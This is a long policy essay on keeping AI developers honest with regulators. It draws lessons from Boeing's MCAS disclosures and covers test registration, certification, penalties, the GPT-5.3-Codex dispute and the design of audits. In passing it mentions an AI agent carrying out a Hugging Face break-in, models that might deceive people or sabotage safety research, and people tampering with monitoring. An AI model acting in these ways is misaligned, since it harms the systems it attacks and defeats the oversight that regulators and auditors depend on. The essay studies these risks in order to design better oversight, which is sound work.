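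The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. They tended to push the nose up in a *high-speed, wind-up turn*, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre that passenger flights don't make. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. At first MCAS could switch on only during that manoeuvre.

Two groups at the FAA had to approve the 737 MAX. One decided whether the design was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much new training pilots needed. Boeing wanted the Aircraft Evaluation Group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" meant sessions in a flight simulator, which would have cost airlines far more and made the MAX harder to sell.

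In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, which was true at the time. Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the airworthiness group but not the training group, which provisionally granted Level B in August 2016, based partly on the old description.

On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was activating at low airspeed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. That was a fair defence until, within days, an FAA employee asked the pilot about the simulator session and he didn't mention what he had seen.

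A week after the session, the two pilots were copied on Boeing's edits to the FAA's draft training report. One edit deleted the reference to MCAS, on the grounds that MCAS operated "outside normal operating envelope". The FAA had agreed to the deletion earlier, when that description was accurate. It relied on the description again and published its report in July 2017, which did not mention MCAS and required only Level B training. Airlines' manuals and training materials also left MCAS out.

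On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned only after the crash how far Boeing had extended MCAS. Boeing told the group in a presentation that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. This was also true, but it omitted that the FAA had agreed based on outdated information. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

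Paul Cassell writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that an honest account from Boeing would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. He is a lawyer for the victims' families, but the trial judge did accept that the people killed were victims of Boeing's crime.

The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay $2.51 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is certain to be caught, and the FAA might never have found out without the crashes.

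Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by running an inadequate compliance programme, as the US Department of Justice later recorded. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department dropped the charge in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The judge wrote that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports, but he held that he couldn't block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In a separate trial in 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

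### Would advance registration have helped?

A developer can't hide nine failed runs if it had to announce the test beforehand. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 registered antidepressant trials with what companies later published in journals. Of the published trials, 94% looked positive, while the FDA's records showed that 51% of all the registered trials were. The FDA could see the difference because it had the full list of trials.

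An AI developer could register a test by sending the authority a dated plan with the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure. Developers test models constantly, so registering every test would be impractical. They would only need to register the tests that a safety case will rely on, and label any other result as exploratory.

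A developer could still run tests in secret before registering one. This doesn't help if the results differ only by chance, because the registered run has the same chance of passing as any other. But a developer with ten different tests could learn which one its model can pass and register that one. The authority can counter this by choosing some of the tasks itself after registration.

Registration wouldn't have caught Boeing, because it failed to correct an outdated description rather than hiding a test result. The remedy for that is a duty to file adverse evidence, including changes that make an earlier statement untrue. Under US chemicals law, for example, companies must promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency about information suggesting that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties over claims that it had withheld information,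 some of it for more than 20 years, on PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Companies can still withhold information despite the duty, but it gave the agency a claim against DuPont when the documents came out.

The EU code requires developers to submit all relevant evaluation results, and the states could require the same. But a developer that must disclose everything unfavourable may submit so much material that the important results are hard to find. The authority should therefore also ask for one page listing the strongest evidence against the developer's conclusion, in order of importance. If a damaging result appears on page 412 of the filing but not in that list, the authority can treat this as evidence that the developer knew of the result and chose not to list it.

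### Templates and comparisons

A standard template keeps developers from choosing what to mention. It works best when the questions are about plain facts. California's form must have a field for why an incident qualifies under the law, which invites a legal argument. Questions such as "Did the model reach any system outside the test?" and "Did it change or delete any record?" are harder to answer evasively. For tests, the most useful question is probably "How many times did you run this, including runs you stopped early?" Templates become outdated because they can't include questions about dangers nobody has thought of, so the authority should revise them after each surprising incident.

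Comparing documents could have exposed the MCAS problem without any investigation. The FAA's airworthiness group knew about the extension, so one meeting between the two groups might have been enough. AI authorities will soon be able to make similar comparisons. From January 2027, the largest developers will have overlapping duties in California, New York and Illinois, as The Paypers points out, and many will also report to Brussels. A developer might tell California that a model has "limited autonomy" and give the AI Office a table of day-long tasks that the model completes unaided. An official who reads both will know to ask the developer about the discrepancy.

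Confidentiality rules will often stop authorities from exchanging filings. Authorities can partly make up for this by asking the developer to list every other public body that has received a document about the model, and to explain any differences between the accounts it gave.

Victims can also provide a check on a company's account. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and cited Hugging Face's technical report, which counted more than 17,000 actions by the agent. They also repeated OpenAI's first account of the motive, which turned out to be wrong. Their letter cited press coverage too, but an article that repeats a company's account can't confirm it.

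### Employees who know what was left out

Someone inside the company usually knows about the other nine runs. California lets certain employees of frontier developers report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and forbids retaliation against them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the act, so a covered employee who sees one can report it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The attorney general will publish a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports for the governor and legislature, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

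The protection is narrow. According to National Law Review, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can sue if the company retaliates. An engineer who only built the test network may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly, although companies often hire outsiders to test models.

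A bigger difficulty is that the employee has to know both the fact and what the company told the authority. At Boeing, a senior engineer confirmed to the chief technical pilot that MCAS worked outside the high-speed turn. Nothing in the admitted facts suggests that the engineer knew what the FAA believed. A simple remedy would be to require developers to show each filing to the staff who did the work it describes before sending it. The authority would also need to see employees' reports alongside the filings. In California, the reports go to the attorney general and the filings to the emergency office, so the two offices would have to cooperate.

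An employee who files a report may be mistaken or have a grudge. The regulator should therefore treat the report as a reason to request specific records, and base its decision on those records.

### A signature from the top

According to PYMNTS, a New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research done by AI, and certification of a developer's filings by a senior officer. The certification requirement resembles a 2002 US law, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

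A signature makes it harder for a senior person to claim later that the filing was somebody else's job. But it does little if that person doesn't know the filing is misleading. Prosecutors attributed Boeing's deception to two technical pilots and found that senior management hadn't facilitated it, so an executive could have signed the 2016 description of MCAS in good faith.

The wording of the certificate therefore matters more than the rank of the signatory. If it reads "To the best of my knowledge, this filing is accurate", an officer benefits from knowing little. A better version would have the officer state that they asked the people who ran the tests whether any result contradicts the filing, and attach the answers. The officer should sign again on the day the authority relies on the filing, confirming that nothing important has changed. At Boeing, the officer would have had to ask the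 technical pilots about contradictory results after the simulator session, and the pilots would have had to answer, though they could have lied.

### Penalties for misleading statements

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* already bans misleading statements as well as false ones. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make one about whether they follow their own framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover filings. There is an exception for statements made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable.

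Legislators weakened the rule before passing it by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The smallest company that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one misleading statement is less than a day's revenue. If the statement brings a release forward by a week, the company may well gain more than it would pay in penalties.

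RAISE Act 2.0 would impose daily penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a later violation could cost up to $90 million over 30 days. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is only about 2% of a day's revenue. But because the penalty grows each day, the company saves money by correcting itself quickly.

A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that liability gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a problem for interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally stay silent. It matters less for filings, because large developers must submit risk summaries. Liability is more likely to make those filings vague, which is another reason to prefer templates that require numbers.

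The ban also has a gap because it covers only statements, and a developer that doesn't mention a test at all may not have made a statement about it. The US Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths in securities law in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), using the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing. A Californian court needn't follow that ruling, but the ban's wording suggests the same distinction. A duty to file adverse evidence would close the gap.

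### Where does honest advocacy end?

Developers are entitled to argue for their models, since a safety case is an argument. If a regulator punished every favourable emphasis, developers would write so cautiously that nobody could learn from their documents. It is hard to decide how one-sided an argument may be.

An authority reviewing a confidential filing is like a judge who hears from only one side, because nobody else will tell it what is missing. When a lawyer appears before a judge without an opponent, the American Bar Association's model rules require the lawyer to disclose all the material facts, including the harmful ones. In an ordinary trial, the lawyer may present only the helpful facts, because an opponent will present the rest.

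On this view, a developer may choose which conclusion to defend, put its best evidence first and challenge the evidence against that conclusion. But if it knows a fact that would probably change a reasonable reviewer's conclusion, it may not word the filing to keep the reviewer from finding that fact.

| In the filing | What the developer also knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The model passed our sabotage test" | It failed nine other runs | Misleading |
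| "The model failed one test, which we think is unrealistic for these reasons" | Two of its own researchers disagree, and the filing summarises their view | Advocacy |
| "We believe the remaining risk is low" | Nobody has assessed the risk from internal use | Misleading, unless the filing mentions this |
| "The model can't browse the internet" | True when written, but a browser was added before the review ended | Misleading once the developer notices and doesn't correct it |

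*Omnicare* (2015), another securities case, supports the third row, which may look harsh because the developer only states a belief. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having asked a lawyer.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's rules came in February 2026, a few weeks after they took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards designed to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

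OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

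Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't show that the new one lacked the ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have been made public since.

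Without OpenAI's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether this was an honest reading or a redefined threshold. The attorney general could find out by asking when the company first adopted the reading. The explanation is credible if the reading appears in documents from before OpenAI knew how the model would score, but it looks much more like a way of avoiding the safeguards if it first appears afterward.

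Good faith may not settle the case in OpenAI's favour either. The good-faith exception protects statements, such as OpenAI's claim that it complied, but the separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. However, a court may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule that it wrote itself and that two careful readers understand differently.

Contract law often resolves ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it, because the drafter could have been clearer. The same rule here would give developers a reason to write precise frameworks, though it might also tempt them to write weaker ones. A milder version would excuse the first ambiguity but require the developer to fix the wording before its next release.

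The act makes it too easy to clarify a framework after the fact. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, it could change a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and leave the old framework on its website for most of a month. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it, and by having every model judged under the framework that was public when its final tests began.

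## What do auditors owe, and how far can an authority rely on them?

An *auditor* is an independent body that examines a developer's claims and states a conclusion that others may rely on. An auditor might have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It can read records that the developer would never publish, and it can spend months on one company when an authority has only days for each filing. But an authority that relies on an auditor is trusting someone else's judgment, and often the developer chose and paid the auditor.

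### Four possible opinions

Financial auditors choose among four conclusions, which would work for AI audits too. Suppose the developer of M, the model in the toy safety case, claims that M made 200 genuine attempts to attack a network and failed every time. The developer hires an auditor to check this claim.

| Opinion | What it means | What the auditor of M might have found |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The claim is right in every respect that matters | Transcripts of 200 genuine attempts, all failures |
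| Qualified | The claim is right except for a limited problem, which the auditor describes | 185 genuine failures, and 15 missing transcripts |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the problem affects all of it | M refused to try in 140 of the attempts |
| Disclaimer | The auditor saw too little to form any opinion | The developer wouldn't hand over the transcripts |

An auditor can't stop a release, but it can refuse to support the developer's claim by issuing an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. That puts pressure on the developer only if someone requires the auditor's support. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the company has to fix the problem. An AI developer could publish an adverse opinion, dispute it and keep selling the model, unless the law attached some consequence.

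A disclaimer of opinion sounds milder than an adverse opinion, so a developer whose transcripts show 140 refusals has a reason to withhold them from the auditor. The authority can remove that reason by treating either one as a failure to support the developer's claim.

Even a clean opinion would confirm only that M failed 200 times, not that the test network resembled a real one or that M is safe to sell.

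### How much certainty does access buy?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by how much the auditor can see and therefore what the auditor can rule out. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; test access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
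| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, full safety cases, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from many | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to every model, and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception by people who have tampered with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
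| 4. Very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The wording of a conclusion often reveals its level. A level 1 auditor might write that it "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, a statement whose reliability depends on how thorough the testing was. A level 2 auditor might write that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

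Level 1 offers little protection against strategic framing, because the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value. An authority worried that a developer will report only the best of ten test runs needs level 2. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. In January they thought level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 and levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

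Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits, which is a reason for some caution about its estimates of cost and readiness. Their interest matters less for the list of what each level misses, because anyone trying to sell audits would have a reason to keep that list short.

An accurate audit can also mislead if it examined the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditing a company's best-behaved product while it runs a riskier system elsewhere. Even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. An audit of the right system can also mislead if an authority still relies on it after the developer has changed a filter or added a tool. An audit opinion should therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse when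 one of them changes.

### What should an auditor owe?

An auditor's independence depends first on its finances. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for advising it, and an adverse opinion would have put both fees at risk. An AI auditor shouldn't own a share of its client, sell it other services or depend on it for most of its income. Its staff should wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because a nonprofit that audits for free still needs the developer to invite it back.

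Few organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer alone, because the work requires people who understand hacking, biology, information security and how companies make decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the result. However well qualified, the lead auditor still has to read what the specialists produce. QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports behind it.

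The auditor should also list what it asked to see and didn't get. Otherwise a reader can't tell a thorough audit from one in which the developer steered the auditor away from the training logs.

Before publication, the developer normally reads a draft and corrects factual errors. This is fair, but it also gives the developer a chance to argue away awkward findings. The auditor should keep the first draft, record each change and the reason for it, and state where it still disagrees with the developer. It should also record disagreements within its own team. An official with only an hour to review an audit would do well to spend it on this record, because it shows which claims an informed person disputed.

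Auditors also owe developers confidentiality, since no developer will open its training logs to somebody who might talk to a competitor. They should keep developers' secrets from competitors and the public, but not from the authority that relies on the audit.

### A danger that the client won't report

Suppose an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement discovers that a developer has switched off the filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents. The developer's managers won't restore it or tell anybody.

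Illinois will require audits, but its act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, has no clause that makes the auditor warn the state. The act protects certain employees who report a danger, but an outside auditor isn't an employee. If the auditor finished its report in June, the developer would have 30 days to send the state a redacted copy. Officials might not read about the filter until July, and only if the developer hadn't redacted that passage.

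American securities law has had a procedure for this since 1995. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act covers auditors who find that a listed company has probably broken the law:

1. The auditor tells the managers and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the matter is material and the managers don't put it right, the auditor reports to the whole board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
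4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't release it from this duty.

The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in that report.

An AI law could copy these steps, except that the auditor should call the authority at once if there is imminent danger to life. The trigger would need different wording, because section 10A covers illegal acts and switching off a filter may be legal.

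Some developers would show an auditor less if anything it saw could reach the government. But the duty to report can be limited to severe dangers that the company has refused to deal with, so a company that intends to fix its problems loses very little. A developer that hides its records also risks a disclaimer from the auditor.

### Rules on their way

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act doesn't mention running the models or interviewing staff.

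The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. That section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should be checking what the developer has told the public and the state. But the audit need not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

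The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company that faithfully followed a reckless one could get a clean report.

The state sees less than the auditor does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators must have expected officials to obtain some. The penalty for skipping the audit is also low, at no more than $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs at least that much. Later violations carry a penalty of up to $3 million, which gives developers a better reason to comply.

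California has begun to regulate AI auditors through AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The act sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. People can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois has no such register, and its act penalises developers but not careless auditors.

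It isn't clear how much work California's registered auditors will have. An early version of AB 1405, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, defined a covered audit as one that another state law required. If that definition survived, the register won't matter to frontier developers until California requires them to have an audit, which SB 53 doesn't do. According to the reporter Richard Ramos, the other new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent audits that "can assess" AI systems for compliance with state law. That makes the audits sound optional for developers.

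New York is building its own expertise. The new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state office, DIGIT, review frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. Developers won't choose the centre or pay its fees, which is an advantage over the Illinois arrangement. The centre should still disclose its donors, because a large gift from an AI company would create much the same conflict of interest.

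US federal action on AI auditing so far consists of a discussion draft in Congress and a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. The draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

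Amodei also committed Anthropic on 12 September to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who is in the building every week can notice a change that a yearly audit would miss, but may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues. American bank regulators, who station examiners at the largest banks, rotate the lead examiners for this reason. Those examiners work for the government, though, and a bank can't make them leave. A developer can withdraw a pledge, so an authority shouldn't rely on embedded evaluators until a law or contract protects their access.

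### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether client-paid auditors tell the truth comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid.

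The audit system had strict rules. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But factories could reportedly buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably skipped the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. Chance decided which of them, about half, would come under new rules:

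- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Other factories paid 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

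Near the end of the study, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both sets of auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
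| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old rules, a clean report should have made a regulator barely more confident that a factory complied. Auditors found 93% of factories within the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found only 41% within it. Even if every factory that complied got a clean report, at most 44% of the clean reports were true (41 ÷ 93), which is only slightly higher than the 41% of all factories that complied.

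The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing auditors who were more honest to begin with.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories.

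The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the most effect. They argue that each change depends on the others. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, for example, and with spot checks alone, a lenient auditor would still get more work. They also found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

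### Would it work with only a few auditors?

AI auditors appear to have the same conflict of interest. Illinois lets the developer choose the auditor, pay it and replace it a year later. The state bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. Gujarat's old rules failed even though they were in some ways stricter than those in Illinois.

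More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it needed, and 42 firms worked in its first year, but only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists strengthening the field of evaluators among California's remaining tasks. Suppose three organisations are qualified, one has just sold tests to the developer, and another has hired the developer's former head of safety. Drawing lots would pick one with a conflict of interest two times in three, and excluding those two would leave only one candidate. With so few auditors, an authority also can't credibly threaten to strike one off.

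AI auditors may also care more about their public reputation than a small engineering firm in Gujarat did. METR has published findings that were awkward for the companies that invited it in. But METR chose this work, and companies that start selling audits because a law has created the demand may not do the same.

The other big difference is that a pollution reading has a correct value, which a second engineer can check at the same chimney, while no instrument measures whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Paying AI auditors to agree with a second reviewer on such questions would reward them for guessing what that reviewer thinks.

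Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Legislators could add audit fees to that charge, so that the state would pay the auditor. If there are too few auditors to assign them by lottery, the authority could at least have the power to veto a developer's choice of auditor and require the developer to get its consent before changing auditors.

Spot checks work for factual findings, such as whether 200 transcripts exist or whether staff followed the release procedure on a certain date. If the authority rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's factual findings, it has a 20% chance of catching a single false finding, a 67% chance of catching at least one of five (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. That is probably enough to deter an auditor who regularly reports false findings. The engineering colleges that did the rechecking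 in Gujarat never audited these factories themselves. The Binghamton centre could do the rechecking in New York if it does not sell audits.

Honest audit reports alone may not change much. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because the regulator had a record of punishing them. A developer that faces a penalty of at most $1 million has far less reason to act on an honest audit.

### What the authority must keep for itself

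An authority that relies on auditors should still decide what they examine. If the developer sets the scope, it can steer the auditor toward its safest product. Illinois's act specifies what auditors examine, which prevents some of this but leaves out incident reports. A better rule would let the authority add a few questions every year, such as whether the developer reported every incident its staff knew of.

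An authority also needs the auditor's *working papers*, the notes and records behind the opinion. Without them, nobody can tell whether the auditor checked carefully or merely signed off. The Illinois act lets a developer forbid the auditor to take notes or to copy or remove anything, and it gives the state no clear power to demand whatever papers exist. A developer worried about leaks could keep the papers in a locked room on its own premises, as long as the auditor may write them freely and officials may read them for several years.

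In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the work of financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Until one exists, the authority has to do the spot checks itself or send somebody it trusts. It should also ask how much the auditor was paid and how many hours the audit took. Gujarat's regulator could have suspected from the price alone that reports were false, and a $50,000 audit of a frontier developer should prompt the same suspicion.

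Finally, the authority should never hand over the decision to the auditor. If M's auditor gives a clean opinion on the 200 failures, the authority may still reject the safety case because the test network was too well defended. It might also accept the case after a qualified opinion. If 15 transcripts are missing but the other 185 show genuine failures, the upper bound on M's success rate rises only from 1.5% to 1.6%. In both cases the authority should give its own reasons, because the auditor assessed only the transcripts, not whether M should go on sale.
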